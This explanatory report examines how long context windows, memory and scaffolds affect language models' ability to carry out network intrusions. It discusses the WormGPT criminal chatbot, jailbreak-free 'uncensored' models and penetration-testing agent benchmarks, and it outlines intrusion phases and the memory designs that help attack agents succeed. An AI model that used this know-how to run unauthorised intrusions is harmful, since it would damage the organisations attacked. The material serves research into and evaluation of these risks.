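# How long context, memory and code output in language models affect offensive cyber capability

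## Where the question comes from and what the terms mean

WormGPT was a chatbot that a seller called "Last" offered to criminals on the web forum HackForums in the summer of 2023. It ran on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting how a passage continues. Its main selling point was that it lacked ChatGPT's refusals, but Last also promised that it could take in any amount of text, remember the conversation and format code. Those promises raise a question that people still ask now that WormGPT is gone, which is how much a language model's ability to break into computer networks, or to help a person do so, improves with longer inputs, memory and code output.

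The promises reached the press in July 2023 through a report by Daniel Kelley for the email-security company SlashNext, which also ran as Security Boulevard's *WormGPT*. Kelley credited the chatbot with "unlimited character support, chat memory retention, and code formatting capabilities". The list closely matches the seller's advertising. Sancho and Ciancaglini reviewed the forum posts in *Hype vs. Reality*, the security company Trend Micro's report on the criminal market. In March 2023 the seller named unlimited characters as a goal. The later announcement offered memory of the conversation and described code formatting as an upcoming feature.

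SlashNext's tests concerned business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment. Kelley described one experiment, in which he and his colleagues told WormGPT to write an email pressing an account manager to pay a false invoice. They judged the result "remarkably persuasive", but did not report sending it to anyone, comparing it with another email or scoring it. Such an email fits in a single short reply, so the experiment made no use of long input, memory or code. Kelley concluded that such tools were a significant threat "even in the hands of novice cybercriminals", but he did not mention any novice who had tried one. Warminsky's *By criminals, for criminals* relayed the same email to a wider audience without adding a test. The feature list was therefore not evidence that WormGPT could carry out any part of an intrusion.

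Later tests of similar products went only slightly further than one email. *Malla* (2024), an academic study of criminal chatbots, scored the output of nine services, not including WormGPT. About two thirds of the malicious code from two of them, EscapeGPT and DarkGPT, compiled, meaning that a computer could turn it into a program. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried a 2025 product that had taken over the WormGPT name and asked it for individual scripts and ransom notes. SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026) describes a similar purchase. After a few prompts, the company's analysts found the product "mediocre at best". All of these tests covered only single outputs. A script that compiles may be a useful component, but an intrusion needs many components in the right order, on machines whose details nobody knows in advance.

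### Tokens and the context window

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. PhyseaWiki, an online guide to how AI works, quotes OpenAI's rule of thumb that one token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for software developers, likens it to working memory and notes that both the input and the model's reply take up room in it. The text the model was trained on does not.

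WormGPT's developer told the computer-crime news site Krebs on Security (2023) that the service had used GPT-J 6B since its launch. GPT-J is an open-weight model from 2021, which means anyone can download its parameters, the numbers set during training. The model's documentation, EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*, gives a context window of 2,048 tokens, which has to hold both the question and the answer. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, that is about 1,500 words or 8,200 characters, perhaps three printed pages.

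A service that advertised unlimited characters with a three-page window probably let users enter any amount of text, including text that the model never took into account. IBM's *What is a context window?* explains that when a conversation outgrows the window, the software around the model has to cut or summarise it. Anthropic describes one common arrangement for chat products, in which the oldest text drops out as new text comes in. A user of such a product can type for hours and scroll back through the whole exchange, while the model works from only the last few pages.

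"Chat memory retention" has the same weakness. GPT-J predicts the next token from the text it is given and keeps nothing between requests. For the chatbot to remember an earlier message, its software must send that message again, and the repeated text counts toward the same 2,048-token limit. The developer also told Krebs that his large data set was the "game changer". A larger training set may well improve a model's answers, but it does not enlarge the context window.

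The figure of 2,048 rests on the developer's word. He declined to tell Krebs where the models behind WormGPT came from, and his advertisement mentioned "multiple AI models", so some customers may have used a model with a longer context window. Code formatting normally means setting program text apart on the screen so that a person can read and copy it, and it plays no part in running the code.

### Agents, scaffolds and tool calls

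WormGPT's seller and testers described it as answering one message at a time, with the user doing the rest. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent can plan towards a goal through several uncertain steps with little or no human oversight. The scaffold is the software that runs the loop, gives the model its tools and manages its context.

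Suppose a parcel company's program has a function that calculates postage, and one of the program's automatic tests fails. A programmer asks an agent to fix it. The scaffold sends the model this request and a list of available tools, such as one that runs the tests and one that opens a file. The model outputs a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and specifies what to do with it. Here, it requests a test run. The tests run only when the scaffold reads this message and acts on it. The scaffold then adds the result to the model's input. The function returned a charge of 10 instead of 12. On the next pass, the model requests the file with the postage function, and the scaffold adds its contents to the input. The function leaves out a surcharge for heavy parcels. The model outputs a correction, which the scaffold writes into the file, and a request to run the tests again.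 They pass and the loop ends.

Each of these steps adds to the model's input, because the earlier messages, tool calls and results normally stay in the context window. At ten tokens a line (a round number, for illustration), just reading a 300-line program file would take 3,000 tokens, more than GPT-J's whole window. The Anthropic guide from early 2026 gives a standard window of 200,000 tokens, and the same file would take up 1.5% of it.

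Papers use the word "scaffold" in slightly different ways. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, applies it to every fixed part of an agent except the model's parameters and treats "harness" as a synonym. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the work of assembling the agent before the first prompt, and "harness" for what runs the tools and manages the context afterwards. The wider sense is more convenient for questions of capability, since changing either the setup or the harness can alter what the agent gets done.

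A model's answers in a chat are a poor guide to what the same model does as an agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues this about safety tests. An agent receives much larger and more complex input than a list of questions, and its outputs turn into actions, so the paper calls it an unsubstantiated assumption that one can infer the agent's behaviour from the model's replies. The paper is about safety rather than skill, but its argument seems to apply to skill too. A model that explains well how to repair a program may still fail to carry out the repair, and a chatbot that writes one good script may be unable to complete the twenty steps before and after it.

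### The outline of an intrusion

An intrusion into a network is also a loop of looking, acting and looking again, but it is longer and has an opponent. It usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the intruder learns what systems an organisation runs and who uses them. Next comes initial access, a foothold on one machine or in one account. This is often of little value in itself because an ordinary account has limited rights, so the intruder tries to gain privileges, the wider rights that an administrator has. The intruder then moves between machines, which is called lateral movement, to reach the objective, such as a set of files to copy or a system to disable. Unit 42 lists reconnaissance, gaining privileges, collecting files and attacking further machines among the things an intruder can do after getting control of a machine. The order of these steps is loose, and reconnaissance is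 repeated because the network looks different from each new machine.

The late steps depend on facts from the early ones. An account name found on the first machine may become useful only on the fourth. A document may mention in passing that a certain server holds the backups, which may explain hours later why that server is worth reaching. An intruder who has lost such a fact must either guess or find it again, which takes time and raises the risk of discovery. The same dependence appears on a smaller scale in the postage example, where an agent that no longer has the expected charge of 12 in its context can't tell whether its correction is right.

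Length alone makes an operation harder to complete. If an operation has n necessary steps, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps, that is about 36% when p = 0.95 and 82% when p = 0.99, so a small gain in reliability at each step more than doubles the chance of finishing. Real intrusions don't fit the formula exactly. An agent can often retry a failed step, which raises its chances, and the steps are not independent, since one forgotten fact can cause several to fail. Both differences make it more important for the agent to have an accurate record of what it has already found and tried.

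There is a case for taking working versions of the features on WormGPT's list seriously. A long context window can hold more of the raw record of an operation, and memory can preserve findings that no longer fit. If the scaffold also runs the code the model writes, the model can carry out a plan without a person in between. But the model still has to pick the right fact out of the record and act on it sensibly. A newer version of the Anthropic guide warns that more context "isn't automatically better", because accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey published in February, still listed difficulty recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the weaknesses of leading systems. It assessed the models of its time, and models have improved quickly since.

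### Feature, autonomous capability and uplift

Discussions of products like WormGPT tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether the product has a given feature. The second is whether the feature raises the model's autonomous capability, or what it can do alone. The third is about uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model than the same kind of person does without it.

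Technical documentation can usually establish whether a feature exists, but for WormGPT there was only advertising, and the one firm number, the length of GPT-J's context window, is difficult to reconcile with it. Testing autonomous capability requires an experiment in which the same model attempts the same tasks with and without the feature. If a window ten times as long doesn't change the success rate, the feature exists but has no measurable effect on those tasks. To measure uplift, researchers need to compare people who work with the model to people of similar skill who work without it. SlashNext's remark about novices was a claim about uplift, and the company supported it with a single email.

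A model with too little autonomous capability to carry out an intrusion may still give real uplift to someone who supplies the memory and judgement it lacks. Fraudulent email is a plausible case. Kelley describes a forum user who advised others to write a message in their own language, translate it and have ChatGPT polish the result. A criminal with poor English might gain a good deal from that without using an agent. The reverse is also possible, since a model may do impressive things alone but add little for an expert who could have done them anyway. Woollven, interviewed in ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?*, took roughly this view of the criminal chatbots. He thought a decent hacker could match their output without an AI assistant.

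Uplift also depends on whether "without the model" means without any AI or with whatever other AI the person could have used. WormGPT's developer told Krebs that it had "no difference from any other uncensored AI", or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round its refusals). If he was right, his roughly 200 paying customers may have gained something compared with using no AI, but almost nothing compared with using the alternatives. One review that ITPro quotes dismissed the product as "just an old cheap version of ChatGPT".

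## How much text a model can hold and use

WormGPT's window of 2,048 tokens was already small when the chatbot went on sale. A timeline of stated windows in *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) lists the same figure for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and 100,000 tokens for Anthropic's Claude 2, which came out in July 2023, the month of SlashNext's report. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had a window of one million tokens by February 2024, and xAI's Grok 4.20 had two million by February 2026. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, so the limit that made "unlimited characters" implausible in 2023 has mostly gone. But a stated window is only the amount of text a model accepts. Separate tests are needed to find out how much of that text the model can use, and whether this helps anyone break into a network.

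### Why length costs memory

Nearly all current language models read their context through attention, a calculation in which each token draws on the tokens before it. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the newest token's query with the key of each token so far to get one score per token. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one and takes the weighted average of the values. The weight on token j is proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where q is the newest token's query, kⱼ is the key of token j and d is the number of entries in each.

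In the postage example, the expected charge of 12 appears early in the context. When the model writes its correction much later, the 12 affects the result only if its key matches the current query well enough to get a large weight. Every extra page adds keys that share the same total weight. This may be one reason models become less accurate as their context fills up.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as new tokens arrive. The software that runs the model therefore keeps them in memory, in what engineers call the key-value cache, instead of computing them again for each new token. The size of the cache is easy to work out:

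cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value × tokens

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. A head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value list. For a large model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, the cache takes 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 MB. At 200,000 tokens that is 66 GB, and at one million it is 328 GB. The model's parameters also need memory, and a second user with an equally long document needs a second cache. Computing time grows quickly too, because reading n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons per head, so doubling the input length quadruples the comparisons.

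Designers have found ways to reduce most of these factors. In many models, several query heads share one key-value head. Without sharing, the example might have 64 key-value heads instead of 8, and a million tokens would take 2.6 TB. Storing each value in one byte halves the cache. Some models replace attention in part of their layers with a running state whose size doesn't grow with the text. Three of the four open-weight models that Lewis (2026) tested on programming tasks in *Same Model, Different Harness* had this mixed design.

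Memory requirements partly determine who can use a long context. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (Nordio and Lotto, 2026) considers an attacker who has only ordinary hardware, and uses models that run in less than 6 GB of memory. At 0.33 MB per token, the cache for about 18,000 tokens would fill 6 GB and leave no room for the model. Small models need less memory per token, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home still can't count on the million-token windows of the large hosted services.

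### Stated and usable length

The usual way to test a long context window is to hide something in a long text and ask the model to retrieve it. OpenAI's MRCR v2 test uses a long conversation that contains several nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third. The harder version has eight of these requests, or "needles".

*Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026), a comparison on a personal website, found large differences between models advertised with million-token context windows. It also shows how a short test can mislead. GPT-5.2 scored 98.2% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but its window ended at 256,000, so it couldn't be tested on longer inputs. GPT-5.4 extended the window to a million tokens and scored 36.6% near the far end. OpenAI's launch page for its newest model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports much higher figures from September.

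| Model | Input length in tokens | Score with eight needles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% | OpenAI |

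Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. The software developer Simon Willison commented that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting difficulties of long contexts, and he may well be right for this kind of retrieval. However, OpenAI designed the test and reported the scores itself, and its launch page has no results for current Claude or Gemini models.

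Finding a passage is also easier for a model than working with it. *Putting It All into Context* (2025) describes a software repair experiment in which researchers put all the files that needed changing at the front of the input, where they were easy to find, and added other files from the same project behind them. As the context grew from 100,000 tokens to a million, the share of faults that the model repaired at the first attempt fell from 39% to 31%. With eight attempts, the share fell from 53% to 47%. The title of another paper, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), makes the same claim in general terms.

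Text that looks relevant but isn't seems to hurt performance particularly. In *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), models had to find and resolve a problem using documents that included many distractors. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 performed about equally with 50 distractors. With 100, GPT-5 scored 0.377 on F1 (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms), Opus 0.293 and Sonnet 0.256. In *CL-bench* (2026), a test of whether models can learn new material from their context, every model did worse as the context grew. More reasoning before the answer made little difference on short inputs and often helped on long ones, but did not remove the decline.

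One such test used material from real penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 short penetration testing tasks, each with one correct response. They placed old tool output and session records in front of each instruction until the text filled between 10% and 90% of the model's window. Accuracy stayed above 90% until the window was 40% full, then fell roughly in a straight line. In 42% of the failures beyond that point, the model ignored relevant information from earlier in the context. In 31% it cited tool output that did not exist, and in 27% it chose a plausible but wrong command.

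Treating 40% as a general rule would be unwise. The test covered GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which have windows of 128,000, 200,000 and one million tokens, so 40% is about 51,000 tokens for GPT-4o and 400,000 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It isn't obvious why accuracy should depend on the share of the window rather than the amount of text. All three models are also about two years old, and retrieval scores have risen considerably since then. No test that required models to work with long material, rather than find a passage in it, included Astra or its contemporaries, so it is unclear how much of the decline remains.

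### The history goes back in at every turn

A current model can use the earlier messages in a chat only because the software re-sends them with each new one, as it had to for GPT-J. Agents commonly work the same way. In the experiments in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), every call to the model included the full history of its interaction with the test environment.

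This has a surprising effect on the amount of text that a model processes. Suppose each turn adds k new tokens. The first turn sends k tokens, the second sends 2k, and the nth sends nk. Altogether, n turns process

k × (1 + 2 + … + n) = k·n(n + 1)/2 tokens.

An agent that takes 270 turns and adds 2,000 tokens at each one ends with a context of 540,000 tokens, which fits in a million-token window. GPT-J's window would have been nearly full after the first turn. Because the model processes the whole context again at each turn, it processes about 73 million tokens in total, 135 times the length of the final context.

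Lewis's records show the same effect on a small scale. One of his models attempted 169 programming tasks with a window of 20,480 tokens. On average, it took about 19 turns and processed about 224,000 input tokens per task, eleven times what the window could hold. Because of this effect, an agent's token budget, the total it may process in one attempt, can be much larger than its context window.

Re-sending text also costs money. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra at the standard rate, so the 73 million tokens would cost about $730, while sending the final 540,000 once would cost $5.40. The actual bill may be much lower, because a provider can keep the key-value cache between turns and compute only the new part. OpenAI has separate prices for writing to such a cache and reading from it. The saving depends on the earlier text staying the same. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026),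 a study of agents with limited windows, assumes in its cost model that each turn can reuse the previous turn's work unless compaction has replaced old history with a summary.

### Reading code and keeping tool output

In security work, a long context window can hold a large amount of program code, where a flaw may depend on lines that are far apart. It can also hold the output of the tools that an intruder or tester runs.

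A very short context window is a handicap when a model works with code. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a critique of research methods in this field, examined 15 papers on finding vulnerabilities with language models. Eight of them used at least one model with a window of 512 tokens or less. In one known case, the line that caused the flaw came after the first 512 tokens, so a model with that window could not identify it. Some published failures may therefore be due to truncated input rather than a lack of skill.

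Once the relevant function fits in a model's context, adding more code has mixed effects. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) compared models that saw a function alone with models that also saw code from related functions. Models did best overall with the function alone, and the added code affected smaller models such as GPT-4.1 Mini most. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli, 2025) tested six older models on more than 750 real files with known flaws. To isolate the effect of position, the researchers moved the same vulnerable lines to different places in files of different lengths. The models tended to miss flaws near the end of long files. Cutting the files into pieces of a suitable size raised recall, the share of flaws found, by over 37% on average.

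*SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools, seems to contradict this. It found that models did better on longer functions and that position made no significant difference. But these results are for single functions, which are far shorter than most files. A longer function may give the model useful clues that a very short one lacks, while a long file mostly adds code unrelated to the flaw.

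Whole code bases are even harder, and agents don't usually load them all at once. In *VulnGym* (2026), agents searched a project's files with read-only commands to find its vulnerabilities. All the models had context windows of at least 256,000 tokens. On the hard cases, three of the strongest scored between 6% and 23% on the most generous of the study's three measures. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 23% in one scaffold and 10% in another with the same window, so how the agent chose what to read mattered a good deal.

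Tool output fills a context window quickly. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of penetration testing with language models, gives an example with a window of 200,000 tokens. If fixed instructions and tool descriptions take up 12,000 tokens and each phase of the test adds 28,000, including raw scanner output and the record of a walk through a website, the window is full in less than seven phases. By the same arithmetic, a million tokens would last for about 35. The example grew out of one of the study's own test runs, in which the model wrote a report that contradicted itself because the evidence from the early phases was no longer in its context. The model could not detect the gap, because a model has no access to text that has dropped out of its window.

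### XBOW's test of Claude Mythos Preview

The security company XBOW tested more directly how much access to code helps. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports on the company's early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong security skills. XBOW ran versions of open-source web applications that had known vulnerabilities and let its agents attack them. An agent passed only if it demonstrated a working attack within 80 actions.

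Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models also received the application's source code. This suggests that Mythos gained more from the code than Opus did. Both percentages compare Mythos with Opus, so they don't measure how much the code improved Mythos's own results.

XBOW also tested the models with the source code but without access to the running site. Removing the site hurt performance more than removing the code, even though the code alone contained enough information to find every vulnerability in the set. Mythos's performance dropped less than the other models' without the site, and the models did best with both. This considerably limits what an intruder can achieve by reading, because outsiders often don't have the source code of a company's own applications and still have to find out how the live system behaves.

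XBOW sells automated attacks on live sites, so its finding that live access matters most is also an argument for its product, as Ziegler acknowledges. The tests may be sound, but the company ran them itself. They are also weak evidence about context windows, because the article doesn't mention window length and Opus 4.6 already had a stated window of a million tokens. Mythos could have done better because it reasons better about code, had better security training or makes better use of long inputs, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

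### Tests that change the window

Testing the effect of context window size means changing only how many tokens the model can hold. *Towards Behavior Tree-Guided Vulnerability Detection with Lightweight LLMs* (2026) comes closest to this. It includes an experiment that gives one small model the same longer code samples at several window sizes, from 4,096 tokens upwards. The aim is to see how many samples the model can process, especially in a bulky format that shows the code's structure as a tree. The model can't find a vulnerability in a sample that doesn't fit, so a larger window should help with this task up to a point. But each sample requires only a single answer, and there seems to be no comparable published test of an agent attempting a multi-step intrusion.

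The best substitute evidence comes from ordinary programming. Lewis ran an open-weight model, Qwen3.6, with three context window sizes on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults with automatic tests. In one setup, the model received its full history at every turn and the run stopped when the window was full. In the other, the scaffold shortened older tool results once the input reached half the window and intervened when the model kept repeating a failed action.

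| Window in tokens | Tasks solved with full history | Tasks solved with older results shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 (25%) | 72 (43%) |
| 43,008 | 76 (45%) | 87 (51%) |
| 262,144 | 102 (60%) | 101 (60%) |

With the full history, the model solved more than twice as many tasks in the largest window as in the smallest. The scaffold closed about half of that gap without enlarging the window. At 262,144 tokens, fewer than 1% of the tasks reached the limit and the two setups performed almost equally, so an even larger window would probably have made no difference. Lewis cautions that the comparison across sizes doesn't isolate the effect of the window, because he ran the three sizes one after another and made some changes in between. Each task also had only one run per setup and a limit of 480 seconds. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if a larger window helps a great deal until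 the work fits, then hardly at all.

Intrusions may well need more context than these programming tasks, because scanners produce so much text. But a larger window only helps a model that can work long enough to fill it. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, a model with 8 billion parameters and a window of 56,320 tokens completed at most 2 of 50 sessions under any setting. It nearly always stopped long before its context was full, so more space would have helped little. A stronger model with 27 billion parameters ran out of context on long tasks and benefited when the scaffold freed up space early enough.

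Nordio and Lotto tested giving agents a fresh context instead of a longer one on capture-the-flag tasks, which are security exercises where an agent must recover a hidden string. When a normal attempt failed, a supervising agent proposed a new strategy and a second agent carried it out with an empty context, returning only a short report. The larger of their two small models solved 39% of the tasks this way, compared with 23% in a single normal attempt. Much of that gain came from trying again. Five normal attempts solved 41%, although they used 13,500 tokens per task instead of 8,700. For the smaller model, two normal attempts did slightly better than the new method and used fewer tokens. A normal attempt took fewer than 3,000 tokens on average, so a full context window probably wasn't the main obstacle for either model.

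Deng and colleagues argue that small context windows are a temporary problem, which newer models with million-token windows have largely solved, but that planning an attack over ten or more steps remains difficult. They ran five penetration-testing agents on 104 web tasks. The agents completed 27% to 39% of the tasks with GPT-4o and 40% to 49% with GPT-5. The researchers take the narrower range as a sign that designs meant to compensate for a weak model lose their value when the model improves. However, the gap between the best and worst agents only shrank from 12 percentage points to 9, and GPT-5 is better than GPT-4o in many ways besides its context window.

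Agents can also perform very differently when they use the same model, and therefore the same context window. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open-source penetration-testing frameworks and two simpler baselines on DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2. One framework scored 83 and another 42. The weaker one improved to 57 when the researchers removed its library of security knowledge, because the library often misled the agent with text that didn't fit the target. Peng and colleagues call memory management a key factor in performance. It includes what an agent keeps, shortens and brings back into its context.

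## How an agent keeps track of a task beyond its context window

Concern about memory in hacking agents dates back to *PENTESTGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which tested how well GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard could break into 13 practice machines. A person carried out each chatbot's suggestions exactly and reported the results without adding advice. The researchers divided the machines into 182 sub-tasks so that a failed attempt could still earn credit. GPT-4 completed 95 (52%) and broke into five of the machines. The models used standard tools fairly well but struggled to connect findings from different parts of an attempt. Several of the same researchers later ran the 2026 test of how accuracy falls as a context window fills.

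The researchers then classified the causes of 195 failed trials. The most common, found in 74 trials (38%), was lost session context, in which the model no longer took account of an earlier result. Faulty commands came next, with 55. The counts for the six causes add up to 285, so some trials must have had more than one cause, and it is unclear how often lost context alone was to blame. For GPT-4, the strongest of the three models, lost context was even in 2023 only slightly more common than an inability to write a working attack, contributing to 18 failures compared with 15.

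GPT-3.5 had a window of 8,000 tokens and GPT-4 had up to 32,000. Deng and colleagues doubted that a longer window would be enough, because a single tool's output could run to thousands of tokens and the models gave more weight to recent text even when the whole conversation fitted. The models tended to keep working on the last service they had looked at until they had nothing left to try, without using earlier findings about other services. Million-token windows have since made the length of tool output less of a concern, but they don't resolve the bias towards recent text.

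Designers use several kinds of external memory, in which the scaffold stores information outside the context window and puts it back when the model needs it. They also use compaction, which shortens what is already in the window.

### Compaction

Compaction replaces older parts of an agent's history with a summary, which the model usually writes itself. Some scaffolds also shorten each tool's output as it arrives. In both cases, the model then works from the shortened text instead of the original.

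Shortening the history saves money as well as space, because the scaffold re-sends it at every turn. For the 270-turn agent in the earlier example, cutting the history to 10,000 tokens whenever it reached 100,000 would reduce total input from 73 million tokens to about 15 million.

Suppose a retailer asks an agent to move its sales records from an old database to a new one. At step 4, the agent inspects the orders table and finds that amounts are in pence up to 2014 and in pounds from 2015. It then works on customer addresses and product codes until step 30, when the history has grown too long and the model summarises it. All that remains of step 4 is "Inspected the orders table: 1.2 million rows, no missing amounts." At step 54, the agent writes the program that copies the amounts. Its context no longer contains anything about pence, so the program copies the numbers unchanged, and a £12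 order from 2013 appears in the new database as £1,200. The tests don't catch the error because 1,200 is a valid amount.

Everything in the summary was true, but at step 30 the model had to choose what to keep before it was clear what it would need at step 54. Peng and colleagues found the same difficulty in penetration testing, where many clues look unimportant until a later step confirms them.

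Long runs may need several rounds of compaction. If each summary keeps a given detail with probability r, the detail survives c summaries with probability rᶜ. With r = 0.9 and five summaries, that is 59%. The formula probably underestimates survival for details the model already treats as important and overestimates it for the rest.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attack Path*, describe logs in which VulnBot, a penetration-testing framework, found the hidden string that would have completed its task but didn't recognize it. The string was in the middle of a long listing, and the model's summary recorded only that it had collected the listing. In a less obvious case, described by Peng and colleagues, one framework recorded that a website had blocked an attempt but left out the reply, which explained what the site had rejected. A plain coding agent kept the reply and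 could use it to choose its next attempt.

An agent's performance may also depend on when it compresses its history. Of the 13 frameworks that Peng and colleagues compared, one compressed its history as soon as it passed 6,400 tokens, and another kept only the ten latest messages. Both performed poorly on harder tasks, and the second often repeated work. Commercial coding agents wait longer but still compress before the window is full, and they keep the latest exchanges word for word. Peng and colleagues judged from the logs that this approach was better. They did not run the same framework with different settings, so the comparison doesn't show how much timing alone affected performance.

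### Task trees

A task tree is a list of what the agent has done and still has to do, with smaller tasks nested under larger ones. PentestGPT, which Deng and colleagues built in response to their findings, writes the tree as ordinary text, with the status and main result of each task. One model session keeps the tree and picks the next task. A second session turns that task into concrete steps, and a third condenses the output. After each result, the first session updates the tree, and a check confirms that only the lowest-level entries have changed, so that a single mistaken update can't rewrite the whole plan.

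In the retailer's case, the agent would see from a tree at step 54 that it had inspected the orders table and still had to copy it. The tree would include the detail about pence only if the model had written it under "inspect". Even then, the detail might be in a different branch from the copying task. Peng and colleagues describe two general weaknesses of trees. Information is poorly shared between branches, and the trees grow large in large tasks. Wang and colleagues add that a tree in plain text can itself become too long for the context window.

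PentestGPT using GPT-4 solved six of the seven easy machines and two of the four medium ones, while GPT-4 alone solved four easy machines and one medium. PentestGPT also completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 alone. Neither solved a hard machine, and Deng and colleagues point out that the design adds no knowledge of vulnerabilities.

They also ran an ablation, removing each part of the system in turn. Without the session that kept the tree, PentestGPT completed only 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full version, fewer than GPT-4 on its own. All versions used GPT-4, so a change of model can't explain the difference. But the missing session had also planned the attack and chosen the next task, and the remaining parts filled the conversation with detailed instructions that obscured the earlier context. The result therefore reflects the loss of both memory and planning, as well as how poorly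 the remaining parts worked together. Removing the part that condensed tool output made little difference, because the 32,000-token context window was usually large enough without it.

### Records of established facts

Some scaffolds store individual findings instead of a summary or a plan. In the retailer's case, the record might contain "Order amounts are in pence up to 2014", with a link to the query result from step 4. The scaffold can put this line back into the context whenever the agent works on order amounts, however often it has summarised everything else.

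Intentest, the system that Wang and colleagues built, keeps such facts in a graph. A proposed action can go ahead only if it is linked to facts in the graph that justify it. Each successful action adds new facts. The system adds a fact only after a test has confirmed it, and never changes it afterwards.

The main danger of such a record is a false entry. If the agent had looked only at recent orders, it might have recorded that all amounts were in pounds. It would then have treated this as settled in later steps, and the mistake would have stayed in the record because nobody can change it. A vague summary might have left the agent some reason to check.

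One safeguard is to accept an observation only if it is an exact excerpt from real tool output. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer version of PentestGPT with this rule. The rule prevents the model from inventing an observation, but not from misreading one. In a run with the older version, which lacked the rule, an agent found the path of a web page inside a program, mistook it for a memory address, and spent the rest of the run on that wrong idea. The newer version's check would have accepted an exact copy of the path.

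Agents can also be wrong about whether they have finished. Eight of the 13 frameworks that Peng and colleagues tested wrongly claimed, on at least one task, to have found the hidden string. Some had mistaken similar-looking text for it. The problem persisted with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so what goes into the record still needs to be verified even with a stronger model.

A simpler form of the same idea is a notebook in which the model writes down its main findings. This can easily fail. In the logs, one framework's agent wrote notes often but read them in only two runs, once while writing its final report and once when a misleading note sent it back to an approach that didn't work. A second framework had a function for saving successful findings, but its developers had never connected it to any agent. A third checked for important findings only every six rounds and missed most of what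 happened in between.

A framework that put its notes back into the context before every call to the model completed a task that required combining several vulnerabilities. Only about one run in six across all the systems did so. This suggests that having the scaffold return the notes automatically is more reliable than leaving the model to look them up. However, the evidence comes from reading logs, and the framework differed from the others in many ways besides its notes.

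### Retrieval from a store

When a store is too large to fit back into the context window, the agent has to search it. A common method converts each record into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The scaffold converts the current question in the same way and returns the records with the closest embeddings. A usual measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity, a·b/(|a||b|), which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

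The notes most similar to a query are not always the most relevant. At step 54, a search for "copy order amounts" might rank twenty notes about orders above the one about pence. Deng and colleagues considered such a store for PentestGPT in 2023, but found that many penetration test results differ only in small details, which led to confused retrieval.

An agent can also search records of other people's work, but these can mislead it, as one framework's library did in tests by Peng and colleagues. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this with Intentest, which compares more than the wording of records. It looks for past cases in which a similar chain of findings led to the same point, and uses them to suggest the next step.

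In an ablation, the researchers switched off the suggestions Intentest gets from retrieval but kept the model, the graph of facts and the tasks the same. Intentest solved exactly the same tasks either way, but with the suggestions it needed an average of 7 rounds per solved task instead of 11, where a round is one cycle of choosing an action and recording the result. The average fell from 18.3 to 9.4 on hard tasks and stayed at 5 on easy ones.

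### Memory shared between agents

Some systems divide the work among several agents, each with its own context window. This leaves more room for each part of the task, but the agents can share findings only through messages or a shared record. If one agent inspects the retailer's orders and another writes the copying program, the second has the detail about the pence only if the first passes it on.

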